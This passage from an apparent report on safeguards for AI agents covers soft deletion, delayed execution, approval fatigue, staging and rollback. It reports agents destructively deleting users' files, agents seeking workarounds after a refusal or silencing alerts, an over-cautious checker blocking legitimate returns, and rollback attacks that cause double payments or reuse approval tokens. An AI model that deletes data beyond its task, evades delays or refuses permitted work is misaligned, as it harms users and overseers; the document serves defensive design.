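A failure at Google Music in 2012 took much longer to surface. The service had a program for destroying music that users had deleted, and on 6 February Google ran a redesigned version for the first time. A timing error caused it to also remove tracks that nobody had deleted. On 6 March, 29 days later, a user reported that some tracks were being skipped. An engineer found the cause the next day, and by 8 March the team knew that about 600,000 audio references were gone, affecting 21,000 users.

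The faulty program was itself the purge step, so a deletion marker set earlier in the application could not have helped, but lazy deletion in the storage system could have. With a 30-day period, the earliest losses would have become permanent on 7 March, the day the engineer found the cause. A 45-day period would have left two more weeks. Google instead restored 436,223 tracks from backup tapes, which took until 13 March. The other 161,000 or so had disappeared before Google backed them up. Most were shop-bought or promotional tracks that Google still had in its store, and it instructed the affected users' devices to upload the rest again.

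Google's 60-day finding is a weak basis for a guarantee. "The majority" could mean 55 per cent of problems or 95 per cent, and the chapter gives no breakdown. The finding also comes from services that many people open every day. If an agent deletes a folder of old contracts, the owner may not look for it until a dispute two years later.

Small deletions may need a longer recovery window than large ones. Google notes that customers will probably notice quickly if a whole database is suddenly empty, but reports of a gradual loss can take days to reach the right person. An agent that wrongly deletes one customer record a day could therefore do more lasting damage than one that deletes the entire table.

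Faster detection can make up for a shorter window. Google suggests an alert when the total deletion rate across all users reaches an extreme level, such as ten times the 95th percentile. If a service has fewer than 2,000 deletions an hour 95 per cent of the time, the alert would go off at 20,000. With soft deletion, the alert can come after the data is deleted, as long as it reaches someone before the window closes. The alert would still miss an agent that deletes one record a day.

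### Damage without a marker

Soft deletion covers only actions that the software treats as deletions. If an agent sets every price in an online shop to zero, no row is marked as deleted, so soft deletion can't restore the old prices. The same is true if the agent replaces a document's text with a blank page. Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the hardest ones involved low-level corruption or deletion that came to light weeks or months after the release of the faulty software.

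A version history protects against overwriting because it keeps the earlier contents, but it may not protect against deletion. Google found its version histories useful after some kinds of corruption but not after most accidental deletions, because some systems discard an item's earlier versions when someone deletes the item. Google's remedy is to apply soft deletion to the history too.

Soft deletion also fails when a command bypasses the application. In the car rental example, only the application's code writes the marker, so an agent with full access to the database could run `DELETE FROM bookings` and remove every row instead of marking it. According to Google, its most devastating sudden deletions came from developers who were unfamiliar with the existing code but were working on the part that deletes data, especially in batch jobs, which process many records at once. A coding agent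 is often in the same position, and may never have opened the file that explains how the application marks deleted rows.

Developers can close much of this gap by moving soft deletion into the storage system, so that every program's delete command only marks data as deleted. Google did this in Blobstore, its service for storing large files, and says that soft deletion saved its customers from much worse losses several times. In an ordinary database, the administrator can also restrict the application's account so that it can mark rows as deleted but not remove them. Some databases take a snapshot before emptying a table, which gives another chance of recovery.

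The same gap exists on personal computers. Pressing the Delete key in Windows normally moves a file to the Recycle Bin, but the command `del`, like `rm` on Linux and macOS, deletes the file directly. Agents do much of their work through such commands and through scripts, so a person who relies on the bin may not have that protection when an agent deletes a file.

### Two file deletions in autumn 2026

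In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer was working on software that analyses historical stock-options data. When TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the story on 25 September, the post was no longer online. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent had been told to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and it finished ten of its eleven tasks without trouble.

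In *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, Antipov (2026) reports that the agent's last task was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror. Nobody has independently confirmed the developer's figure of 48,218 for the rest.

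Git could not restore the files because it keeps its version history in a folder called `.git` inside the project, and the script had deleted files there too. InternetUA writes that Git's index survived. Git could still list thousands of file names, but it no longer had their contents. The developer also admitted to having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository.

Other Reddit users proposed file-recovery software and shadow copies, which are snapshots that Windows can take of a disk. This advice suggests that the files were not in the Recycle Bin, which scripts usually bypass when they delete files. The reports don't include a successful recovery. A recycle bin might have helped if the script had used it, but a copy of the Git history on another machine would have been much safer.

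In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* reports that the files were later recovered through the file-storage service Dropbox. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, specifies that Baude recovered everything using Dropbox's version history.

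Cross adds that neither the Claude model nor the way it accessed the files is public, so it is unclear whether the deletion bypassed the computer's trash. Dropbox had kept copies on its servers, so deleting the files from the computer did not destroy every copy. If the agent had also been able to use Baude's Dropbox account in a browser, that protection might have been weaker, because Dropbox lets account holders delete files permanently.

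### Cost, clutter and the right to deletion

The extra storage depends on how much data a service deletes each day. If a company deletes 0.2 per cent of its data daily and keeps it for 60 days, the deleted data takes up only 12 per cent as much space as the live data. But a service that deletes 10 per cent a day, perhaps because it stores temporary files, would need six times its live storage just for deleted data. Google warns that long retention is expensive for short-lived data. Such a service could keep deleted temporary files for a short period and everything else for longer.

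The clutter from deleted rows can be a bigger problem than the space they take up. They slow down searches if the database has to read past them, and a developer who forgets to exclude them may show customers bookings that no longer exist. Arvind and Liu describe how large numbers of tombstones in Cassandra can slow reads until they time out, and how cleaning them up can then overload the database. Netflix's deletion service removes deleted rows from the live database and records their full contents in a log on cheap storage, from which engineers can restore them for 30 days. The service also deletes more slowly when the database is busy.

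The strongest objection to soft deletion is that people who delete their data often want it destroyed. A user who deletes private photographs may not expect support staff to be able to retrieve them for another two months. Google treats timely destruction as a requirement and advises against lazy deletion in systems that have to guarantee it. Operators can address the objection by setting a firm limit on how long deleted data is kept. The limit has to cover every layer, because the periods add up. Thirty days in the trash, 60 days of soft deletion and 14 days of lazy deletion come to 104 days, which would break a promise to destroy data within 90. The operator could keep that promise by shortening soft deletion to 45 days, for a total of 89. Backups also need a limit, which erasure law complicates.

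Some data should be destroyed sooner, such as intimate images that someone uploaded without the subject's consent. An operator can let the agent hide this data immediately but require a member of staff to approve its early destruction.

### Who may purge

Soft deletion gives little protection if the account that deletes data can also purge it. An agent can do both without bad intentions. Suppose a server's disk is full and someone asks an agent to free up space. The agent might empty the trash, since everything in it is supposedly unwanted. If the same agent put the wrong folder there an hour earlier, that folder is now permanently lost, even though both commands looked reasonable.

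Soft deletion can also protect data from attackers who delete it deliberately. Google reports that people who hijack an account commonly delete the owner's data before using the account to send spam. Hijackers can empty the trash, as the owner can, but they can't reach the soft-deleted data, which only Google's authorised staff can restore.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applies this separation to backup services. Its *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* recommends soft deletion by default and advises that no customer account, including those used by administrators and programs, should be able to delete or overwrite soft-deleted data. If a customer needs to destroy a backup early, the customer and the provider should agree to it out-of-band, through a channel that someone who has taken over the customer's systems doesn't control. A telephone call to a known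 number would be one way.

Some other permissions also let an account purge data. An account that can shorten the retention period from 30 days to zero can destroy everything in the trash without issuing a purge command. An account that can change the `deleted_at` dates can do the same by backdating them, because the purge job will then treat yesterday's deletion as two months old. In the car rental example, the database should set the date itself when the agent marks a booking as deleted, and the agent's account should not be able to edit it.

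Even when all these permissions are assigned correctly, someone who deletes everything can wait for the purge job to erase it permanently. The NCSC therefore wants alerts for mass deletions and changes to retention periods, including failed attempts, and wants them to reach the owner even if the owner's systems are compromised. An email to a mailbox that the agent manages would not meet that standard.

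## Delayed execution

Under delayed execution, a system accepts a request now but carries it out only after a waiting period, during which someone can cancel it.

Suppose an agent mistakenly deletes all of a car rental company's current bookings at 18:00 on a Friday. With soft deletion, the bookings vanish from the staff's screens immediately, and staff discover the mistake when the first customer arrives on Saturday. With a 48-hour delay, the counters work normally all weekend, and if someone cancels the deletion before 18:00 on Sunday, the company loses no bookings and has no interruption in service. But the counter staff see nothing wrong, so they have no reason to cancel it. If nobody checks the pending requests, the bookings disappear on Sunday evening anyway. A delay therefore needs an alert, whereas soft deletion often causes enough disruption for people to notice the mistake without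 one.

Data can also change during the wait. If an agent asks on Monday to delete a folder and a colleague saves a new contract there on Wednesday, a deletion on Friday destroys the contract too. Just before it acts, the system should check whether anyone has used the data since the request, and hold the request if so.

### Scheduled deletion of encryption keys

AWS requires a wait of 7 to 30 days, 30 by default, before it deletes a customer's encryption key, because losing the key means losing the data it encrypts. The customer can cancel the deletion at any time during the wait. However, the key stops working almost immediately, as in soft deletion, so this is a borderline case of delayed execution.

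The early loss of use helps because applications that need the key start to fail while it still exists. Customers can also set up an alarm that goes off when anything tries to use the key. But the failures don't always come in time. AWS services often use the customer's key only to unlock a second key, which encrypts the actual data. A service that has already unlocked the second key can keep working until it next needs the customer's key. An archive that people open once a year would probably cause no failures within 30 days, and AWS keeps no record of what each key has encrypted.

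Some keys come in pairs, with a public key that encrypts data and a private key that decrypts it. People who have downloaded the public key can keep encrypting data during and after the waiting period before deletion, without any warning. AWS's alarms can't detect this, and once the private key is deleted, nobody can decrypt that data.

Whoever schedules the deletion sets the waiting period. An agent with that permission can choose seven days, so an operator should plan on seven days rather than 30.

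### What a delay needs

A delay needs a queue that the requester cannot skip, an alert that the requester cannot silence, a person with the time and authority to cancel, and a rule for what happens if nobody answers.

Every route to the action has to pass through the queue. PocketOS lost its database through an API that skipped the 48-hour wait that Railway's dashboard imposes. The safest arrangement gives only the queue permission to delete, so the agent's account can only add requests to it. The queue should also lock each request and its date so that the agent cannot change the target after someone has reviewed the request.

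An agent told to wait may try to get around the delay. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for workarounds after a refusal. An agent that needs disk space today may respond to a two-day wait by deleting something else, so the queue has to cover that deletion too.

The NCSC recommends delaying requests to delete or alter backups, provided the owner can rely on receiving an alert even when their own systems are compromised. A message that the backup provider sends directly to an engineer's phone is more likely to meet this condition than one that passes through the company's servers. Ensuring that an alert arrives is harder when a capable agent is trying to silence it than when the agent has made a mistake. An engineer is also more likely to act on "The live bookings database, last used two minutes ago, will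 be deleted at 18:00 on Sunday" than on "Volume 7f3 scheduled for deletion."

The NCSC ties the length of the wait to the owner's monitoring schedule. If someone reviews pending deletions every Monday, the wait has to be longer than a week. Reviewers also take holidays and fall ill, which is why *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026) assigns every payment on hold to a responsible role and a named replacement, with deadlines for review. The person who receives the alert needs permission to cancel, or they can only alert someone else. Operators can grant this permission fairly widely, because a wrong cancellation usually does little harm if the requester can submit the request again.

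Systems differ in what they do when nobody responds before the delay ends. AWS deletes the key. *Right to History* (2026) proposes a control layer for agents that treats a held action as refused if it times out, and lets the agent do other work in the meantime. The banking design escalates the case when time runs out but never releases the payment. A system that treats no response as a refusal is effectively requesting approval with a deadline.

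Refusing by default is better when nobody could repair the damage. If the action is a nightly removal of temporary files, refusing by default would fill the queue with requests that nobody wants to read, and the disk might fill up too. Acting by default is reasonable in that case, as long as someone can still restore the files from elsewhere.

### Replicas that run late

A replica is a second database server that repeats every change made on the main one. An ordinary replica protects against a broken server but not against a bad command, because it repeats the command within moments. The MySQL manual page *Delayed Replication* describes a replica that waits a set time before repeating each change. The main database still makes each change immediately.

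AWS's *Configuring delayed replication with MySQL* gives the steps for recovering a table that someone has deleted by accident. With a one-hour delay, they could go like this:

1. At 14:05 an agent runs `DROP TABLE bookings` on the main database. The bookings vanish at once, but the replica will not repeat the command until 15:05.
2. At 14:40 an engineer stops the replica, which takes effect immediately. The replica now shows the database as it stood at 13:40.
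3. The engineer finds the command's position in the log of changes and has the replica replay the log up to the point just before it. The replica now holds every booking made before 14:05.
4. The engineer makes the replica the new main database.

The last step discards anything customers wrote to other tables after 14:05. Copying back only the bookings table would avoid that loss, but the engineer would have to check that it is still consistent with the newer data in the others.

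If the engineer had not noticed until 15:10, the replica would have dropped the table too. Engineers usually learn of the mistake from the damage itself, because it affects customers on the main database immediately. Unlike soft deletion, a delayed replica also protects against overwritten data.

GitLab (2019) describes how engineers used a delayed replica of the company's own service to restore a label that a user had deleted from a project, along with the label's links to issues and proposed code changes. The recovery took under 90 minutes. An older copy of GitLab's instructions sets the replica's delay at eight hours, which suits a company with engineers on duty around the clock better than one that closes for the weekend.

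Recovery can go wrong. GitLab's *Deleted Project Restoration* warns engineers not to run the usual resume command once the replica has reached the chosen point in time. The command turns the replica into a main database, which can no longer apply changes from the original. Someone ran it by accident during an earlier incident, and the engineers had to rebuild a whole group of servers. They now restart the database software instead.

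A delayed replica also takes longer to replace a failed server, because it has to catch up first. It loses little data, since it has already received the changes and only delays applying them. MySQL describes a setup with two replicas, one kept up to date for server failures and one delayed for mistakes. An agent that works on the main database should have no access to the delayed replica, because a single reset command there sets the delay to zero.

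### Time locks

A blockchain contract is a program on a ledger that many computers share, and it often controls its users' money. Usually an owner account can change the contract's settings. Anyone who steals that account can weaken the contract's security immediately, and nobody can reverse the transfers that follow. A time lock puts a public waiting period between proposing a change to the settings and making it.

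OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller* documents contract code that other developers can reuse. The timelock owns the contract it protects, so nobody can change that contract directly. A proposer schedules an exact operation, which starts a timer, and an executor can run the operation once the timer expires. A canceller can stop the operation at any point before it runs. Users who dislike a pending change can withdraw their money before it takes effect.

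The only way to shorten the minimum delay is to schedule that change through the lock and wait out the current delay. If the delay is one day, an attacker would have to wait a day to reduce it to zero, and others could see the pending change during that time. In many company systems, by contrast, an administrator can switch off a waiting period as easily as any other setting.

By default, proposers can also cancel operations, so someone who has stolen a proposer's account could block the operation that would remove that account. An honest canceller can block the thief's operations, but a proposer can reschedule an operation after it is cancelled. Rescheduling restarts the timer, but the canceller still has to catch every attempt.

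Hyperlane, which makes software for connecting blockchains, recommends delaying operations by at least one day and giving cancellation rights to people who can respond quickly. It lets anyone execute an operation once the delay is over, so that a valid change doesn't depend on the proposer coming back. A newer version of this mechanism in OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference* adds a deadline after which nobody can execute the operation. A deadline would also be useful for AI agents, because a deletion that made sense when it was requested may be a mistake a few months later.

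### Delay compared with approval

Many agents instead ask a person to approve each risky action before it runs. A careful person who understands the request can prevent the damage entirely, but it is doubtful that people stay careful. InfoQ (2025) reported that Anthropic confined its coding agent, Claude Code, to set folders and network addresses partly because of approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" may pay less attention to what they approve.

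Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone is not very informative, since most requests are probably harmless. The post also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

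Real users might not do as badly as 13.6 per cent. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic used the result to promote an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The drop during long sessions is more informative, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

People without a software background also approve too many actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), such participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to decide on every action approved 40 per cent of the unrequested ones, and 12 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

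Fatigue is probably not the whole explanation, since 18 prompts are not many. Another group in Yan's study first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending and deleting, and mostly chose "ask". They saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average, but approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions that reached them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because anyone who chose "never" for a kind of action no longer saw requests for it. Still, it doesn't support the idea that fewer prompts are enough to make people careful.

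*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Reading the code carefully afterwards doesn't help if the agent has already deleted a database, because the deletion may never appear in the code.

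Some approval prompts do not tell even an attentive user what a command will do. Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts could show whether an action is recoverable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose rotating the people who supervise agents and adding deliberate friction at important points.

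Approval is the better choice when an action is irreversible, rare and needed soon, and the person asked to approve it can judge it. One example is sending a signed contract to a customer. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, irreversible actions were rare enough that a person could consider each one carefully.

Delay works better than approval when the work isn't urgent and someone other than the agent's user is more likely to spot the mistake. For example, a developer may approve deleting a database that seems unused, while the accounts department, which uses it every month, would object at once. Delay also suits agents that run overnight, when nobody is available to approve their actions. For the most destructive requests, an operator can use both approval and delay, so that a person who approved by reflex has a few days to reconsider.

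Alerts cause fatigue too, and ignoring one can be worse than ignoring an approval request, because a queued deletion usually goes ahead unless someone cancels it, while an action that needs approval doesn't happen without it. Operators should therefore keep alerts rare, for instance by sending one message about 500 files instead of 500 messages.

### Urgent work

The main objection to delay is that some actions cannot wait. If a thief has an access token, a 48-hour wait before revoking it gives the thief two more days to use it. Hyperlane advises against time locks for actions that must run immediately during an incident.

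The usual argument is that only destructive requests need to wait. Revoking a token, for example, could run immediately because it destroys no data and the owner can issue a new one. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, makes a tool wait only if developers have marked it unrecoverable, as with external email and payments. The wait ends when the agents ahead in the order have committed their work, rather than after a fixed time.

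Many urgent requests combine a step that must happen now with a destructive step that can happen later. AWS advises customers who are unsure about deleting a key to disable it instead, since they can enable it again. The same division works elsewhere:

| Problem | Do now | Do after a wait |
|---|---|---|
| A key may have leaked | Disable the key | Delete it |
| Customer files are publicly readable | Block outside access | Delete the files |
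| An intruder controls a server | Disconnect the server | Erase its disk |

Waiting to erase the disk also preserves evidence of what the intruder did.

Some harmful requests look like routine security work. For example, an agent could revoke the access of everyone who can cancel a queued deletion. This leaves nobody able to stop the deletion, even though revoking access destroys no data itself. Changes to the queue, its alerts or the accounts of people who can cancel should therefore also be delayed, unless a second person approves them.

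A few actions are both urgent and destructive, such as remotely wiping a stolen laptop. The operator needs a way to bypass the queue for these, and the agent must not hold the bypass credential. A person could authorise the wipe out-of-band by telephoning someone who holds that credential.

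## Staging, checkpoints and rollback

A waiting period delays the agent's work as well as any damage, because the agent can't see the result of a request that hasn't run yet. Staging avoids this delay by letting the agent work on a version of the system that already includes its changes, while the real system stays as it was until someone commits (applies) the changes.

Staging is easily confused with checkpoints and rollback. A checkpoint is a saved state, and rollback means returning to it. Suppose an agent wipes an online shop's price list at 14:00 and somebody notices at 14:20. If the agent was working on the live shop, rolling back to a 13:59 checkpoint restores the prices, but customers will have seen an empty list for 20 minutes. With staging, customers would have seen the normal prices, and the owner would only have to discard the agent's changes.

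Engineers also use some of these words in other senses. The "staging environment" at PocketOS was a separate copy of the system for testing. In Git, to "commit" means to save a version, which is closer to making a checkpoint.

Staging has two main drawbacks. Customers can't use the staged work until somebody reviews and commits it, and staging doesn't suit a step whose result has to come from outside, such as a bank's answer to a payment request.

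### Copy-on-write

Copy-on-write makes it practical to save a checkpoint after every command because it copies only what changes. Making a full copy each time would be impractical.

Suppose a system takes a checkpoint of a project before an agent edits `prices.csv`. The checkpoint starts out as little more than a list of where each file's contents are on the disk. When the agent edits the file, the system writes the new contents to an unused part of the disk and leaves the old contents in place. The checkpoint's list still points to the old prices, while the current list points to the new ones. To roll back, the system switches to the checkpoint's list.

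If the agent changes three files between checkpoints, 100 checkpoints add about 300 megabytes to the original gigabyte, while 100 full copies would add 100 gigabytes.

These checkpoints save disk space by storing an unchanged file only once, however many checkpoints include it. If a disk fault destroys that copy or an agent deletes it, the file is lost from every checkpoint. Checkpoints are therefore useful for undoing mistakes quickly, but they don't replace a backup kept elsewhere.

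### YoloFS

YoloFS is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and finds files. Zhong and colleagues built it for agents that work on a person's own computer. They illustrate it with an agent that builds a program containing a malicious library:

1. The agent runs the build command. YoloFS sits between the command and the entire disk, so the command can't reach a file without going through it.
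2. A script in the library tries to read the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines. YoloFS pauses the script and asks the user whether it may read that file. The user refuses. If the user hadn't answered in time, YoloFS would have refused automatically.
3. Suppose the script also changes one of the user's settings files. YoloFS saves the changed version in its own store and leaves the real file alone.
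4. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot (a checkpoint of the staged files) and shows the agent which files changed and which access it blocked.
5. The agent recognises the attack, returns to the previous snapshot and tries a different library.
6. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them, discards them or leaves them staged. The agent can't commit changes or alter the permission rules.

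YoloFS asks for permission in step 2 because reading a secret cannot be undone. The prompt names the file, so the user doesn't have to work out what a build command might do. The answer can also become a rule that applies to any command that later tries to open that file.

Returning to a snapshot doesn't erase the abandoned changes, so the agent can restore them if the return was a mistake, and the user can see what happened.

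YoloFS keeps one up-to-date map of the files and records past changes in a separate log, so a growing history doesn't slow down ordinary work. OverlayFS, a standard part of Linux that can also stage changes, needs a new layer for each snapshot and may have to search all of them to find a file. In the researchers' tests, it slowed as layers accumulated and failed at about 50 snapshots.

To test whether agents notice hidden damage, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small projects in which a routine command did something destructive. In one, a tool that was supposed to check code for errors deleted source files. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, received no hint to look for damage. Without YoloFS, the damage occurred in ten of the 11 tasks. In the other, the agent inspected the program first and asked the user.

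With YoloFS, the agent saw the list of changed files and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes, which stayed staged so that a user could still reject them. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but thought it was a normal part of deployment.

The real files were safe in all 11 tasks, but in the three misses, only the user's review could stop the damage from reaching them. The study didn't test whether users would catch it, and those who tend to approve prompts without reading them may do the same with a list of changes. The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to spot than they would be in a project with thousands of files.

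The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as moving or searching a file. Claude Code succeeded in 99 per cent of them with YoloFS and 98 per cent without it, and the average number of interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. OpenAI's agent Codex, which normally runs commands in a sandbox, also averaged 0.4 interruptions without YoloFS and succeeded in every task. These results suggest that staging causes little disruption in everyday use. They don't show how well people would respond to the agents' requests, because an automated tester approved them all.

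### Undo in other systems

YoloFS protects only files, but other researchers have built undo into different parts of an agent's work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returns a stuck agent to an earlier point in its task. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses agents to repair faults in cloud services and reverses any repair that makes matters worse. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies compensating steps to agents. *POLAR* looks for a way to reverse a call before allowing it.

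| System | What it restores | Who or what decides to undo | What carries out the undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| YoloFS | Files on the user's machine | The agent during the task, the user at the end | The filesystem |
| AgentRewind | Files in the agent's working folder, and the agent's context | The agent | Software that runs around the agent |
| STRATUS | The cloud settings that the agent changed | A fixed rule about the system's health | A program that works back through a list of recorded changes |
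| SagaLLM | An acceptable state, through steps such as cancellations | A failed step or failed check | Compensating calls |
| POLAR | Nothing, because it only allows or refuses calls | Does not apply | Does not apply |

An agent's context is the text it works from, including its instructions, its earlier calls and their results. AgentRewind restores the context together with the files, and adds a note the agent wrote about what went wrong.

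Zhuang and colleagues tested whether rewinding helps an agent complete engineering tasks. Whenever the agent submitted its work, an automated checker reported the first unmet requirement, and a run ended after five consecutive submissions failed on the same requirement. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2 per cent of the 82 tasks when it could only continue from where it was, and 87.8 per cent when it could also rewind.

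In one case, an agent using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini had to repair an astronomy library while leaving six deliberately faulty test images unchanged. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which replaced the six files with valid images. Without rewinding, the agent created new faulty files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the mistake, recovered the original files and kept the repairs it had already made.

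Restoring only part of an agent's state can be worse than restoring nothing. In one experiment, rewinding the agent's context but not the files lowered the success rate to 43.9 per cent, well below the rate without any rewinding. This was probably because the agent's picture of the files no longer matched the disk.

The large gain may partly reflect the choice of tasks. The researchers built them around routine operations that the usual tools can't undo, where rewinding should help most. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, success rose only from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent. Both tests measured whether the agent finished its work, so they are weak evidence of how much harm rewinding prevents.

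AgentRewind also depends on the agent detecting that it needs to roll back. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent's call for a rollback as a request for review by a separate model, which decides whether to roll back. That model also reviews the work at intervals in case the agent has missed a problem, though it can miss the same problems as the agent. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives tested.

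A rollback can make an agent's surviving notes false. "I have installed the library" was true when the agent wrote it but may be false once the files return to an earlier state. Yu and colleagues therefore record such notes as history that the agent has to check again. The problem is greater for agents that keep memories, permissions and unfinished commitments between sessions. In *Always-On Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues survey 435 works. They call rollback "the rarest capability" and find that research on such agents concentrates more on storing and retrieving this information than on recovering from errors in it.

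**STRATUS.** The STRATUS agents work on live systems without staging. Before a repair, the system records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and compares the severity of the fault before and after. Severity is a weighted sum:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service promises + *w*₃ × lost capacity

If severity is the same or lower after the repair, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the recorded changes, starting with the most recent. Despite its name, this agent makes no judgements of its own. STRATUS refuses any action it cannot undo, or replaces it with one it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

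Chen and colleagues prove that a fault's severity never exceeds its starting value once a repair has finished or the undo agent has reversed it. For example, if a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, the undo agent brings it back to 15. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which they concede is hard for application data and effects outside the system. The proof also allows severity to rise during a repair, when customers may be affected.

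Another gap in the severity score is that losing an archive nobody is using might not change it at all, because the score counts alerts, broken promises and lost capacity. The system guards against such a loss by refusing unrecoverable actions, but the researchers admit that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

STRATUS, using the model GPT-4o, fixed nine of 13 simulated cloud faults. It fixed three when it could retry but not undo failed repairs, and two when it had only one attempt. This suggests that failed repairs make later ones harder, although 13 faults is a small sample. STRATUS also fixed nine of 18 faults in a second set, but eight of these are weak evidence because the simulated fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected component. A real hardware fault or wrong setting would probably persist after a restart. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026),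 a review of the field, notes that the evidence for practices like this comes mainly from code repositories and test systems rather than live services.

For each booking in a trip, SagaLLM records what it would need to cancel it, such as the confirmation number and the cancellation deadline, and which other bookings depend on it. If the flight falls through, SagaLLM can cancel the hotel and train that depended on it and leave the rest of the trip unchanged.

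Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems, including a family dinner disrupted by a late flight, without making any real bookings. They showed where ordinary models dropped earlier constraints. One plan left a turkey unattended in the oven. The comparison is mostly descriptive and doesn't measure how often a compensating call succeeds.

Before an agent's tool call changes anything, POLAR checks a hand-written list of ways to reverse each tool's effects. It refuses the call if it finds no way to reverse the effects or if the weakest step in the reversal scores below 0.8. In tests with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, the average task score improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting.

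With POLAR, four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, but five did worse on the shop tasks. The shop calls it blocked most often were returns and exchanges, which customers can legitimately ask for. In a further airline test with one model, a version that refused almost every change did about as well as the full system, so the improvement may come from general caution rather than from the search for ways to reverse actions. POLAR never ran the reversals it found, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

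### A payment made twice

Rolling back an agent doesn't recall what it has already sent to other systems. Worse, the agent may forget that it sent anything.

Payment services commonly guard against double payments with a reference number, treating two requests with the same number as one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how a restored agent gets past this protection:

1. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank makes the payment.
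2. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service sends back a malformed reply, which crashes the agent.
3. The agent's software restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment.
4. The agent has no record of having paid, so it makes the payment again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a new request, and Bob now has $1,000.

In an experiment with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten restored runs and in none of the ten runs without a restore. The reference number had existed only in the part of the agent's context that the restore erased. Ten runs are a small sample, but this explanation doesn't depend on the exact rate.

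Rewinding an agent can also restore an approval it has already used. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use token to delete one customer's data. After the agent uses it, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to just before the deletion and tells it to delete another customer's data. This attack worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but failed when the server kept its own list of used tokens.

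The remedy in both cases is to keep the record of completed actions outside the state that rollback restores. A payment tool could create the reference number itself and look up earlier payments for the same task before sending another. Zheng and colleagues propose a more general version, in which a layer between the agent and its tools logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second model compares each new call with the log. If a payment differs only in its reference number, the layer returns the earlier reply without sending the payment again. If the recipient has changed, the layer blocks the call unless the agent's operator explicitly starts a new line of work. The researchers haven't built the layer yet and acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes an existing recovery system, Crab, which similarly gives a restored agent saved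 replies so that it doesn't repeat completed actions.

Repeated calls also happen without an attacker. Zheng and colleagues looked at 12 popular agent frameworks and found user reports or official warnings of related problems in all of them, including emails sent twice and customers charged more than once. None of the frameworks guarantees that a call takes effect only once.

AgentRewind avoids part of the problem because it restores the steps before the checkpoint from its log instead of running them again. The agent could still repeat a payment it made after the checkpoint. The money has already been sent, but the restored context has no record of the payment unless the agent mentions it in its note.

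### Work done after the checkpoint

As with switching to a delayed replica, rolling back a whole system erases anything customers have written since the checkpoint, so the undo should cover what the agent changed and as little else as possible. If the agent corrupted a shop's prices, staff would still have to check what customers paid before the prices were restored.

Some products undo too much. Zheng and colleagues cite a report from a Cursor user who complained that undoing one agent's work also reverted other agents' work on the same project.

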